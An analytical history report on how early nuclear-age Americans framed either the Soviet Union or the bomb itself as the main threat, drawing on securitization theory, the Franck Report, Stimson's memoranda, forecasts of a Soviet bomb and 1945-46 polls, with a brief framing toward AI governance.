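# The Soviet Union or the bomb as the threat: competing framings in the early nuclear age and what they suggest for AI

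## What it means to name the rival or the weapon as the threat

The United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War and used two of them against Japan in August 1945. No other country had one for the next four years. During that time, the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union broke down into the Cold War, which lasted until around 1990. American leaders, scientists and voters had to make sense of a new weapon and a new enemy at about the same time, and they heard two accounts of the danger, which this report calls the rival framing and the weapon framing. In the rival framing, the Soviet Union was the main threat and American bombs were a protection against it. In the weapon framing, the bomb itself was the main threat to everyone, whoever held it.

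Many people partly accepted both framings, and most American policies up to 1972 drew on both, so it is hard to say which prevailed at a given moment. The choice has come up again with artificial intelligence (AI), where a government can treat either China or the technology as the danger. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) wrote *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history of the years 1944 to 1951, for a research centre on AI governance that was looking for lessons.

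### The weapons and the main events

In the bombs of 1945, a chain reaction split the nuclei of uranium or plutonium atoms, a process called fission. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima released about as much energy as 15,000 tons of TNT. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of hydrogen nuclei, and its designers can make it almost as large as they like. The first full-scale American device, in 1952, was roughly 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

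- 16 July 1945: American scientists set off the first nuclear explosion, in the New Mexico desert.
- 6 and 9 August 1945: American aircraft drop atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Wheeler (2025), in *Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, puts the civilian dead at Hiroshima alone at between 70,000 and 140,000 by the end of the year.
- 14 June 1946: Bernard Baruch presents the American plan for international control to the United Nations. "International control" was the term of the time for placing atomic energy under an international authority or binding international rules.
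- 29 August 1949: The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.
- 31 January 1950: President Truman announces that the United States will go on with work on a hydrogen bomb.
- 1 November 1952: The United States tests its first full-scale hydrogen device. The Soviet Union tests a comparable weapon in November 1955.
- 1 March 1954: Radioactive fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll sickens Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.
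- October 1962: The two powers come close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.
- 5 August 1963: The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign a treaty against all nuclear tests except those underground.
- 1 July 1968: The same three governments and dozens of others sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.
- 26 May 1972: President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sign the first agreements limiting long-range missiles and missile defences.

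### How a danger becomes a matter of survival

Securitization means presenting something as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. The concept is useful for comparing the two framings. It comes from a group of scholars who worked in Copenhagen from the late 1980s, and *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets it out most fully.

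The speaker who presents something as a threat is often a head of government, but can be a scientist or a protest movement. The speaker points to the threat and to a referent object, which is whatever needs protection from it, such as a nation, a language or a species. The audience is the people whose acceptance the speaker needs for an extraordinary measure, one they would not ordinarily put up with. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, for example, Congress gave the government a monopoly on the material for bombs and allowed the death penalty, in peacetime, for passing on atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States.

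Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde compare the securitizing claim to a bet, a promise or the naming of a ship. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* explains that saying such words is an act, not just a description of the world. But a ship has its name once the right person has spoken, whereas a president who calls something a threat to the nation's survival securitizes it only if the audience accepts the claim.

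*'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka 2016), a survey of the field, distinguishes between an audience's moral support and a formal mandate. Its example is the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, when Tony Blair failed to win over public opinion but got the vote he needed in Parliament. Conversely, *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (Vuori 2024) notes that the leader of a movement may convince thousands of people that an issue is a matter of survival without changing its official status. This could also happen in American nuclear policy. A popular treaty could fall short of the two-thirds vote it needed in the Senate, and a campaign could draw large crowds without changing how bombers were deployed.

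The 1998 theory dealt mostly with states that present one another as threats. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) added macrosecuritization, in which the referent object is larger than a state, such as a civilization or humanity. Political actors can tie smaller security claims to claims on this scale. During the Cold War, for example, a government facing a rural rebellion could present it as part of the world struggle over communism and hope for money and arms from abroad. According to Vuori, Buzan and Wæver proposed four cases of macrosecuritization: the Cold War, the case against nuclear weapons, climate change, and the war on terror.

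The rival framing, like the weapon framing, could be about protecting mankind and not only a nation. Each side in the Cold War held that its own way of life was the best one for people everywhere, so an American who wanted more bombs could claim to be defending civilization just as sincerely as one who wanted none. They disagreed about whether civilization needed protection from a hostile system of government or from physical destruction.

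Vuori gives a mostly discouraging account of the anti-nuclear case. Scientists and private campaigners took the lead and had some powerful images, the best known being the Doomsday Clock of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by veterans of the bomb project. World Politics Review's *Apocalypse Now* records that the clock first appeared in 1947, set at seven minutes to midnight. Vuori (2010), in *A Timely Prophet?*, studies its later changes as a long series of securitizing claims on behalf of the whole world. The Cold War also brought real limits, including the treaties of 1963 and 1968. But the campaigners never persuaded the leaders of the nuclear states to give up their weapons, so Vuori considers the anti-nuclear macrosecuritization a failure.

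That standard is demanding, because a campaign can fall far short of abolition and still change what governments build, where they test and what they are willing to sign. Abolition is also unusually hard to secure, because it takes power away from the people who have to agree to it. Claims about national security, by contrast, usually give governments more authority and money.

### The two framings as arguments

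The rival framing amounts to roughly the following argument. The Soviet government is hostile and will expand wherever it meets no resistance. It respects strength and will break promises that nobody can check. The United States wants its bombs only to prevent an attack or to answer one, so they add little danger and remove a good deal. The United States should therefore keep an arsenal large enough for deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. It should accept only limits that preserve that protection.

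The weapon framing treats the bomb itself as the threat. One aircraft can destroy a city, and no defence will stop every aircraft. Any industrial country can learn the science, so a monopoly will not last. Once several hostile states have bombs, fear, accident or miscalculation will sooner or later set them off, whatever anyone intends, and a state cannot remove that risk by enlarging its own arsenal. States should therefore bring the weapon under common rules, through international control or disarmament, and be ready to give up some of their independence to do so. This reasoning was not confined to pacifists. Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of power politics, came to think that nuclear weapons had changed the meaning of human existence and did not merely extend older kinds of destruction. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*, counts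 Morgenthau among the thinkers who considered some form of world government because of the bomb.

Here are the same two arguments in the terms of the theory:

| | Rival framing | Weapon framing |
|---|---|---|
| Typical speakers | Presidents, military planners, members of Congress | Atomic scientists, some officials, peace campaigners |
| Threat | The Soviet Union, including its bombs after 1949 | Nuclear weapons in anyone's hands |
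| Referent object | The United States and its allies, or the "free world" | Humanity |
| Audience | Congress, voters, allies | All of these, and the Soviet leadership |
| Extraordinary measure | Secrecy and a large nuclear arsenal in peacetime | Foreign inspectors at home, an international authority, fewer weapons or none |

I think the row for the audience matters most.

A president who saw the Soviet Union as the threat could act with the consent of Americans and their allies, but a remedy for the threat of the bomb would work only if Moscow agreed too. When Baruch told the United Nations in June 1946 that its members had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones), he most needed to convince the Soviets. Their refusal blocked the remedy and gave Americans a fresh reason to think that the Soviet Union was the problem.

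A person can consistently believe both that the Soviet government is dangerous and that nuclear war would be a catastrophe for everyone. The two framings conflict when the remedy for one danger makes the other worse, as when a new weapon reassures allies but also speeds up an arms race. Deterrence draws on both framings, because it uses the horror of nuclear war, the main premise of the weapon framing, as a reason to keep the weapons.

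Much therefore depends on how long deterrence can last. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article on the history of the bomb, starts from the common belief that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer. According to the author's summary, deterrence may be unlikely to fail soon, but it will fail eventually, and the damage will then be far greater. Someone who accepts all of this could favour deterrence for the length of a presidency and oppose it over a century. Defenders of deterrence can answer that the rivalry itself could end within a century, in which case deterrence only has to work until then.

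### What about the facts?

Critics of securitization theory complain that it neglects material facts. The objection is clearly strong for nuclear weapons, since a hydrogen bomb destroys a city whether or not anyone has called it a threat. Lewis-Jones calls nuclear war an objective existential threat that puts humanity in a state of emergency whatever governments say. Material facts also limit what policymakers can do once an audience has accepted that something is a threat. Farrand's *Promising security, delivering dependency* describes how the European Union successfully presented access to computer chips as a matter of survival, but then faced the years it takes to build the capacity to make them.

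But facts about a weapon do not determine what people will do about it. Threats, as Vuori puts it, "do not come with labels". By the end of 1945 Truman, Stalin and the atomic scientists all knew what had happened to Hiroshima, but they drew very different conclusions. The 2026 article builds on the political scientist Nathan Sears's work on why states fail to act on threats to humanity. Its summary describes Truman as half persuaded that the bomb called for international control and Stalin as probably never having considered such control. The political scientist Alexander Wendt wrote in 1995 that five North Korean nuclear weapons worry Americans more than five hundred British ones.

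This reply seems right about differences between people who look at the same facts, but it is weaker on change over time. The United States had about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and more than 31,000 nuclear warheads in 1967. The claim that nuclear war could end civilization was a forecast in 1946, but by 1967 it was much closer to a description of what the arsenals could do, and this presumably affected who believed it. The theory allows for this, since Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde include the conditions historically associated with a threat among the things that help a claim succeed, though critics can fairly say that they make too little use of it. For the nuclear case, it is sensible to treat arsenals, fallout and missile ranges as evidence that made each framing easier or harder to believe, and then to check separately who believed it.

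### A test of acceptance

Checking is not straightforward. The 1998 book requires only that a claim gain enough resonance to make emergency measures possible, and Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka find this rather vague. They discuss a proposal to look for changes in policy, but note that policies can change a little or a lot. Acceptance probably comes in degrees as well, so it makes sense to measure it in steps, each of which asks for more than the one before:

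1. Leaders use the language. They say that the weapon endangers everyone, and they include their own country's weapons.
2. They rank this danger above others. When fear of the bomb and fear of the rival point to different policies, fear of the bomb decides the matter.
3. They accept a costly restraint, giving up something that their own armed forces or weapon designers wanted and could have had.
4. The leaders of both great powers do so.

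The first step comes first because it requires little. The fourth comes last because restraint by one side does not reduce the other side's weapons.

The phrase "the bomb in Soviet hands", like its variants from the autumn of 1949, mentions both a weapon and a rival. One way to sort such statements is to ask whether the speaker would still be worried if only the United States had the bomb. Someone who would not be worried holds the rival framing and sees the bomb as just the latest thing to fear about the rival. Truman's reaction was more mixed. When he announced the Soviet test in September 1949, he said that it showed once again the need for effective and enforceable international control, which is the language of the first step. Four months later he approved further work on the hydrogen bomb, adding that the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.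 That announcement contains both framings, but it falls short of the second step because it put the weapon first and left control until the Soviet Union agreed to acceptable terms.

The test has to deal with leaders who call the bomb a danger to mankind while building more bombs, because such leaders are common. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, wrote a top secret memorandum on 28 August 1945, which the LessWrong post *Wasn't Attlee wrong?* reprints. He warned that time was short and wanted joint action with the United States and the Soviet Union to prevent disaster. In January 1947, he and a small group of ministers decided to build a British bomb. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate in a secret paper, so he very likely meant what he wrote, but his sincerity was not enough to get him past the first step.

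President Eisenhower is a harder case because he offered a restraint. In December 1953 he warned the United Nations that atomic war could destroy civilization, and he proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their bomb material to an international agency for peaceful use. This proposal resembles the third step, but it did not involve the sacrifice that the test requires. Eisenhower noted in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position, which is reasoning that owed a lot to the rival framing. Only weeks before the speech, he had also approved a policy of treating nuclear weapons as no less available for use than other munitions, and during his presidency the American stockpile grew from a little over a thousand warheads to nearly twenty thousand.

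Treaties can mislead in the same way. The preamble to the 1968 treaty refers to the devastation that a nuclear war would bring to "all mankind", and both superpowers signed it, but its main prohibition applied to countries that had no nuclear weapons. The superpowers agreed not to pass theirs on and to negotiate in good faith about disarmament, but they kept their arsenals. There is a stronger case that the 1963 treaty reached the fourth step, because both sides gave up a kind of testing that their weapon designers valued.

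China does not fit the order of the steps at all. When it tested its first bomb in October 1964, its government promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons and proposed a world summit to ban them. Vuori searched Chinese leaders' statements, military doctrine and diplomacy for arguments that nuclear weapons threaten the survival of humanity, and found none. Chinese officials objected to stronger powers using the bomb to bully weaker ones, and they wanted their own bomb so that nobody could bully China. Their pledge is a real restraint that has shaped the size and readiness of Chinese nuclear forces, but it came without the language that is supposed to precede such restraint. Even a restraint that requires real sacrifice is therefore not enough to show that a government saw the weapon as the threat. The reasons its leaders gave at the time, in public and in private, must also show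 that they saw it that way.

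## The atomic scientists' case that the bomb threatened everyone

American officials who came to see the bomb itself as the threat mostly took the idea from the people who were building it. Some of those scientists were worrying about the years after the war well before they had a bomb that worked. By the end of 1945 many of them had settled on a more definite version of the argument for the weapon framing:

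1. The United States has no lasting secret.
2. There is no defence against atomic bombs, and none is in sight.
3. The American monopoly will be short. The Soviet Union will probably have a bomb within about five years.
4. Unless governments reach an agreement first, they will race to build more and better bombs, and the race will make war more likely and much more destructive.
5. So only international control can make Americans, or anyone else, safe.

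Physicists could speak with some authority about atomic secrets, defences and how long a rival would need to build a bomb. But they had no special knowledge of how governments behave, and their critics focused on that.

### Bohr's advice to Roosevelt

Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the atom, escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, and the British then told him about the bomb project. He raised his worries with Churchill in May 1944 and with Roosevelt that August. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) quotes at length from the memorandum he had prepared for Roosevelt, dated 3 July 1944.

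Bohr noted that the project, though huge, had proved smaller than expected, and that the scientists kept finding easier ways to make bomb material, so more countries would be able to afford bombs. If those countries competed in secret, the danger would remain permanently after the American advantage had ended. Governments would need to go beyond the usual kind of treaty and open their factories and military preparations to one another. None would do so unless the others did too and all of them received a guarantee of common security.

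Bohr thought this difficulty could help improve relations on other matters, because states that had to show one another what they were doing would have less reason for suspicion. But the United States would have to approach the Soviet Union while the two were still allies and before the bomb was ready. In a second memorandum, of March 1945, he warned that a late approach might look like "an attempt at coercion".

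Roosevelt was encouraging when he met Bohr, but within a month he and Churchill had decided against telling the world about the bomb with a view to international control. In the note recording their decision, now known as *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) after the British code name for the project, they also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. Churchill thought Bohr had come "very near the edge of mortal crimes", as Zaidi and Dafoe record. Truman did speak to Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945, two weeks before Hiroshima, but he mentioned only a new weapon of unusual destructive force and did not suggest talks about controlling it, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*.

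Nobody can know what an earlier offer would have achieved. Stalin's spies had already told him about the project, so the offer would have revealed little to him. But Bohr believed that an understanding "could hardly fail to result" once other governments had thought about the consequences of refusing, and he gave little evidence about Stalin's government to support this.

### The Franck Report

The fullest early version of the argument came in June 1945 from the project's Chicago laboratory, where James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate, chaired a committee of seven scientists. One member was Leo Szilard, who in 1939 had pressed the American government to start work on a bomb. The Franck Report (1945), addressed to the Secretary of War, considered two ways the United States might stay safe without any international agreement. The country could keep its discoveries secret, or build bombs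 so fast that nobody would dare to attack.

The committee thought secrecy would fail because scientists in other countries already knew too much. British scientists had followed the basic advances throughout the war. Soviet physicists had understood the main facts by 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years. The United States could not monopolize uranium either. The largest known deposits were in Western hands, but the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and was very unlikely to have none. The committee expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw level.

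Building faster would give the United States more bombs without protecting it from a sudden attack. An enemy who expected to lose a long contest might be more tempted to strike first. It could also hide bombs in American cities beforehand and set them off together. The committee estimated that within ten years an attacker with ten tons of atomic explosives could wreck at least 500 square miles. Without an agreement, it saw no protection except breaking up the big cities and scattering their people and factories across the country.

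This part of the case depends on whether the victim of a surprise attack could still hit back. Bernard Brodie, a strategist at Yale, agreed with the scientists that there was no real defence. In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946) he noted that on their best day against German flying bombs the British had shot down 97 out of 101, but that Londoners would not have thought this a good record if the other four had been atomic. Brodie concluded that a country should protect its means of retaliation to deter attack. In 1945 those means were bombers on open airfields. Missile submarines, which are very hard to find, began patrols in 1960. The committee's objection to deterrence was therefore much stronger in the first fifteen years than afterwards.

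The committee also opposed a surprise atomic attack on Japan. It argued that a government that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it would struggle to persuade others that it wanted the weapon abolished, so it proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island instead. Even if control was hopeless and a race was certain, the committee argued, the United States should put off revealing the bomb for as long as possible, because revealing it would start the race.

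The committee suggested two methods of control. An international board could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough to make bombs, but this would also rule out nuclear power. Alternatively, the board could let countries produce what they liked and track every pound of uranium, perhaps with additives to make the material unusable in weapons. The additives would not have worked, though the scientists believed they would. Either method needed inspectors, since no country could "stake its whole existence on trust in other nations' signatures".

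The report's weakest claim is that only a lack of trust, not a lack of desire, stood in the way of an agreement. The committee inferred that because every country dreaded nuclear war, every country would want international control. But a government can dread nuclear war and still prefer having its own bomb to letting foreign inspectors into its factories.

### Stimson changes his mind

Secretary of War Henry Stimson was a 77-year-old Republican lawyer with no connection to the scientists' politics. In April 1945, in the *Memorandum discussed with the President* (Stimson 1945), he told Truman that the United States would almost certainly not remain the only country able to build the bomb. In July, he still doubted that the United States could safely share the discovery before the Soviet Union put its promised constitution into effect, and he wanted to explore how the American head start might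 help bring that about.

By 11 September Stimson had dropped internal Soviet reform as a condition. In the *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he argued that Soviet leaders would so resent a demand for reform that it would make an agreement less likely. He also thought that if the Americans went on negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would trust them less and work harder on their own bomb.

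Stimson wanted to talk to the British and then offer Moscow a deal. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. It would lock up the bombs it had, and none of the three countries would use one in war unless all of them consented. Stimson wanted to bring in the United Nations only at the end, because he thought the Soviets would not take seriously a proposal from a conference full of small countries. He admitted that he was gambling on Soviet good faith, and that the Soviets might get the bomb a little sooner as a result.

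Stimson considered the bomb a bigger problem than the Soviet Union. He wrote that without it, relations with Moscow might not even be pressing, and he proposed to give up something valuable to deal with it. But he left office ten days later. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that his coming retirement made the proposal easier to make, since it could add to his legacy at little personal risk.

Robert Patterson was about to succeed Stimson, so retirement does not explain his support for Stimson's proposal. In the *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, he wrote that the best-qualified experts gave the Soviet Union between four and twenty years to build a bomb without help, and that this should guide American policy. He added that Stimson had not proposed to reveal how Americans produced their bombs.

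### How long would the monopoly last?

Patterson's range was wide because the experts disagreed. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, had written in September 1944 that the Soviets could have a bomb in three or four years. From November 1945 onwards, General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge of the bomb project, usually said it would take them twenty years. That December he told a public meeting in Washington that the bomb was a problem for their grandchildren. Most of the forecasts below come from the historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*

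| Forecaster | Date | Forecast for a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | Three or four years |
| The Franck committee | June 1945 | Three or four years after the first American demonstration |
| Groves, at the War Department | September 1945 | Seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace |
| Szilard, to a House committee | October 1945 | Perhaps six years |
| Groves, to a Senate committee | November 1945 | Fifteen to twenty years, more likely twenty |
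| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | Five years |
| Arthur Compton, wartime head of the Chicago laboratory | May 1948 | At least four years, and perhaps not before 1970 |
| Central Intelligence Agency | September 1948 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

The Soviet test of August 1949 came four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. The Franck committee was almost exactly right. Bush and Conant were right if they were counting from the end of the war, but about a year too early if they were counting from their memorandum. Gordin points out that forecasters were often vague. Few said whether they meant a first test or a usable stockpile, and people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947.

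Groves had seen more secret information than anyone, yet his public forecast was among the worst. He had reasons for it. The war had ruined much of Soviet industry, and he knew, but could not say publicly, that a trust he had helped set up controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. Gordin thinks these obstacles did slow the Soviets down. But Groves left out Stalin's willingness to force the project through whatever the harm to the population, and he also seems to have ignored the Soviet spies in his own organization.

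The physicists did not foresee all this either. Many of them had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought them quite able to do the physics, but their forecast was right partly for reasons they didn't know about. Not all of them agreed with it, as Compton's guess shows. In 1948 Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, also expected a long wait. The Franck committee was also badly wrong about how soon other countries would catch up. In 1955 the United States still had more than ten times as many warheads as the Soviet Union.

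The forecasts mattered because the sooner the Soviets were going to have a bomb, the less the United States would lose by giving up its monopoly. Suppose that the United States had opened talks at the end of 1945 and needed two years to get a control system working. If the Soviets were going to have a bomb in 1949, Americans would have given up less than two years as the only nuclear power, and they might have prevented an arms race. They would have given up more than seventeen years if the Soviets were going to need until 1965. Groves and James Byrnes, who became Secretary of State in July 1945, both had hopes that depended on the monopoly lasting. Groves expected the bomb to bring a long-term military and diplomatic advantage, and Byrnes wanted to use the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable.

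Stimson wrote that whether the Soviets took four years or twenty to get the bomb mattered much less than whether they were willing partners when they got it. This is a good argument only if an early offer would have made them more willing and a long monopoly would not. Somebody who believed Groves's forecast of twenty years, and who thought the Soviet system might soften by 1965, had a sensible reason to wait. The four-year forecast was also awkward for the scientists' own plan. If Soviet leaders expected to have a bomb that soon, they had little reason to make large concessions to end an American monopoly that was about to end anyway.

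Groves's view prevailed in the White House. During the war, security rules had stopped Bush, Conant and Szilard from openly arguing the point with Groves. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Truman believed in early 1946, because of Groves, that the monopoly would last a long time. At times Truman went further than Groves. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, reports that Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement.

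### The scientists go to Washington

After Hiroshima the scientists could argue in public, and they quickly organized. Groups from the project's main sites formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists in November 1945 and soon expanded it into the Federation of American Scientists. The Chicago group started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December. In May 1946 Albert Einstein and Szilard founded the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, a small group of famous scientists that set out to raise a million dollars for the other groups. It published a list of facts that it claimed all scientists accepted. The list resembled the argument at the start of this section, except that the committee wanted to go beyond international control and eventually abolish war.

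The scientists' first fight was over who would run atomic energy in the United States. In October 1945 Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, drafted by the War Department, which allowed serving officers to sit on the governing commission and set long prison terms for breaches of secrecy. The House committee planned a single day of hearings but added another, on 18 October, after the scientists protested. Szilard gave his six-year forecast at that second hearing. The historian Jessica Wang, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, counts about thirty scientists who went to Washington that autumn and gained influence "in excess of their numbers". In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for a civilian commission.

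The scientists connected the domestic question to the international one. They thought that a country which left atomic energy to its army would look as if it meant to keep the bomb as a weapon, and that strict secrecy at home would rule out the openness Bohr considered essential. They got much of what they wanted. News of Soviet spies in February 1946 revived support for military control, but the Atomic Energy Act that Truman signed in August kept the civilian commission and gave the military an advisory role. However, the Act's secrecy rules cut off even the British, who had helped build the bomb. The civilian commission would also make bombs and guard an "atomic secret" that the scientists had spent a year telling people did not exist.

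The scientists used fear deliberately. Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, opened a magazine article in January 1946 by telling readers that he was writing to frighten them. Two months later the Federation helped publish *One World or None*, a short book of essays that sold about 100,000 copies. In it, the physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described how the same kind of destruction would look in Manhattan. The book also included Bethe and Seitz's five-year forecast, titled "How Close Is the Danger?"

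### What Americans told the pollsters

Pollsters began asking about the bomb within weeks of Hiroshima. In September 1945, Gallup asked whether the bomb's development was a good thing. Jackson's *The Quarter's Polls* (1946) compiles national polls from the last three months of 1945, and Zaidi and Dafoe take several more from historians. The questions in the table are shortened.

| Date | Question | Answers | Source |
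|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Is the development of the bomb a good or a bad thing? | 69% good, 17% bad | Gallup |
| September 1945 | Should the United States share the secret with other countries? | About 70% no | Zaidi and Dafoe |
| September 1945 | Can it keep the secret for long? | About 90% no | Zaidi and Dafoe |
| October 1945 | What will be the country's most important problem in the next year? | 42% jobs, 2% controlling the bomb | Jackson |
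| October 1945 | Should there be international control through the UN Security Council? | 17% yes | Zaidi and Dafoe |
| October 1945 | Should the great powers and others agree never to use the bomb in war? | 67% yes | Zaidi and Dafoe |
| October 1947 | Is Russia making atomic bombs in quantity? | About 60% yes | Zaidi and Dafoe |

The September answers about the secret can be consistent, though Zaidi and Dafoe take them as a sign that public opinion was not entirely coherent. Someone who expects to lose a monopoly in five years may still want to enjoy it until then. The October answers are not contradictory either, since promising never to use the bomb requires much less of a country than handing control of it to an international body. The 67% and 17% figures show that most Americans would accept the language of a common danger but few would accept a remedy that required them to give something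 up.

The most detailed evidence comes from a survey that social scientists organized through Cornell University in 1946, with interviews in June and August, before and after American bomb tests at Bikini Atoll. Eberhart (1947) reported the results in the *Bulletin*. By August, 98% of the public had heard of the bomb, and almost everyone thought it immensely destructive. But half of respondents said they were not worried about it at all, and only a quarter admitted to being worried. Of those who were not worried, only one in seven thought the bomb posed no threat to Americans. The others mostly said they could do nothing about it, or that it was the government's job to worry. One apple picker said he had no reason to worry about the bomb because he was getting a dollar a bushel.

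The public had accepted only part of the scientists' message. Hardly anyone thought that other countries would never build a bomb, and only 5% expected them to take ten years or "a long time". But just a quarter accepted that there was no defence against the bomb, and well over a third believed that the United States would develop one before other countries had the bomb. The scientists' prestige undermined their warning, because people who expected a defence often reasoned that scientists clever enough to invent the bomb could surely invent a defence against it.

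International control had little public support. A third of the public could not say what the United Nations was for. Those who could were overwhelmingly against giving it control of the bomb, and most of them took this to mean handing the secret to foreigners. Many had just said that foreigners would soon have the bomb anyway, but they did not connect the two points. The charge of incoherence is therefore partly right, at least for these people. They reasoned that the whole world was safe from atomic war as long as only the United States had the bomb, because Americans had no wish to attack anyone. This is almost entirely the rival framing, which treated the Soviet Union rather than the bomb as the threat.

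### Were the scientists naive?

In the summer of 1946, George Kennan, an American diplomat who had just returned from Moscow, met members of the scientists' movement and reported to the State Department that politically they were "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". Truman similarly dismissed Oppenheimer as a "cry-baby scientist" after Oppenheimer came to see him in October 1945 and talked about having blood on his hands.

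The charge of innocence was partly unfair. The scientists had judged the length of the American monopoly better than Groves. The Franck committee had insisted on inspection rather than relying on signatures. Stimson and Patterson, who had spent years running a war, accepted most of the scientists' argument. The scientists also showed in the fight over the May-Johnson bill that they could lobby, although they coped badly with the spy scare a few months later. Alice Kimball Smith's history of the movement, *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), describes how rumours of a congressional investigation at Oak Ridge, one of the project's main sites, then made some of them more cautious about supporting international control.

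But Kennan had found the weak point in the scientists' argument. They could show that international control would be safer than an arms race, but not that Stalin would agree to it on terms acceptable to Americans, and they tended to treat the need for an agreement as a reason to expect one. A scientist could answer that trying carried little risk, provided that the United States kept its bombs until the system worked. Bush drew up a plan in November 1945 in which the Americans gave up their weapons only at the last stage. That would have limited the risk to the United States, but it gave the Soviets a reason to refuse, since they would have had to open their country to inspectors while the Americans still had the bomb.

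### Did the fear backfire?

Paul Boyer made a different criticism in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), arguing that the scientists' campaign of fear helped prepare Americans for the nuclear build-up the scientists wanted to prevent. People who had learned to picture Manhattan in ruins wanted protection, and American superiority was easier to imagine than a world authority. Groves needed to change the scientists' argument only slightly to make the case for superiority. In January 1946 he told Congress that there must be either an enforceable world agreement or "exclusive supremacy" for the United States and its dependable allies. Anyone who accepted that choice would support supremacy if the agreement failed.

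Later polls fit this account. Time magazine reported a Gallup finding that 55% of Americans thought developing the bomb was a good idea, down from 69% in September 1945. Yet 70% wanted the United States to keep making bombs, up from 61% in May 1946.

There are reasons to doubt, however, that the campaign frightened Americans into wanting more bombs. Half of the people in the Cornell survey were not worried at all. Some of them took comfort from the bomb's power, because they thought no government would dare to start a war in which anyone might use it. American commanders seem to have expected fear to weaken public resolve. Zaidi and Dafoe quote a Joint Chiefs of Staff report which warned that impressing the horrors of such wars on democratic peoples could endanger American security while people in police states remained unaware of them.

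Distrust of the Soviet Union probably explains more. Most people in the Cornell survey thought Americans could not depend on Russia to be friendly, and Eberhart found that their wish to keep the bomb secret was often related to these misgivings.

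## The case that the Soviet Union was the threat

During 1946 many American officials came to share the public's distrust of the Soviet Union, and they used it to argue for keeping the bomb. They claimed that Moscow would expand where it could and break its promises. They also argued that the Soviet army was so large, and the Western armies had shrunk so fast, that only American atomic superiority kept a balance in Europe. If that was right, abolishing the bomb would be a mistake even if Moscow kept its word, because nothing would then offset the Soviet army.

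### The events of 1946

Mistrust between the allies had been growing since early 1945, as Zaidi and Dafoe note, but it hardened quickly in February and March 1946.

On 3 February the broadcaster Drew Pearson revealed that Canada had uncovered a Soviet spy ring, and the Canadian government confirmed it on 15 February. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected the previous September with more than a hundred documents. In March British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had worked on the wartime project in Montreal. He admitted giving Soviet agents a written report and tiny samples of uranium. Many in Congress concluded that the United States had a secret worth guarding and an enemy trying to steal it, though a scientist could have used the same case to show how hard it is to keep atomic knowledge secret.

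A week after the broadcast, Stalin said in a speech that capitalism produced wars and that Soviet industry had to be ready for anything. Washington asked its Moscow embassy to explain Soviet behaviour. George Kennan, who was then running the embassy, answered on 22 February with what is now known as the Long Telegram, which ran to more than 5,000 words. He traced Soviet hostility to an old Russian sense of insecurity and to a dictatorship's need for foreign enemies to justify its harshness. He wrote that Soviet power did not respond to reason but was "highly sensitive to logic of force".

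This directly challenged Stimson's hope of winning Soviet trust. If Kennan was right, Soviet hostility came from within the regime and no American gesture would end it. But Kennan also wrote that the Soviet Union was much weaker than the West, had no fixed timetable and usually withdrew when it met strong resistance, so the United States could handle the problem without a general war. James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, circulated the telegram widely, and its warnings seem to have made more of an impression than its reassurances.

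Crises over Iran and Turkey appeared to confirm Kennan's account. A wartime treaty required British and Soviet troops to leave Iran by 2 March 1946. The British left on time, but the Soviets stayed in the north, where they were protecting a separatist government. The United States supported Iran's complaint at the United Nations. The last Soviet troops left in May, after Iran had promised the Soviets an oil concession, which its parliament later rejected. In August Moscow pressed Turkey to share the defence of the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean, which would have meant Soviet bases there. Truman decided to back Turkey even at the risk of war, and Moscow dropped the demand.

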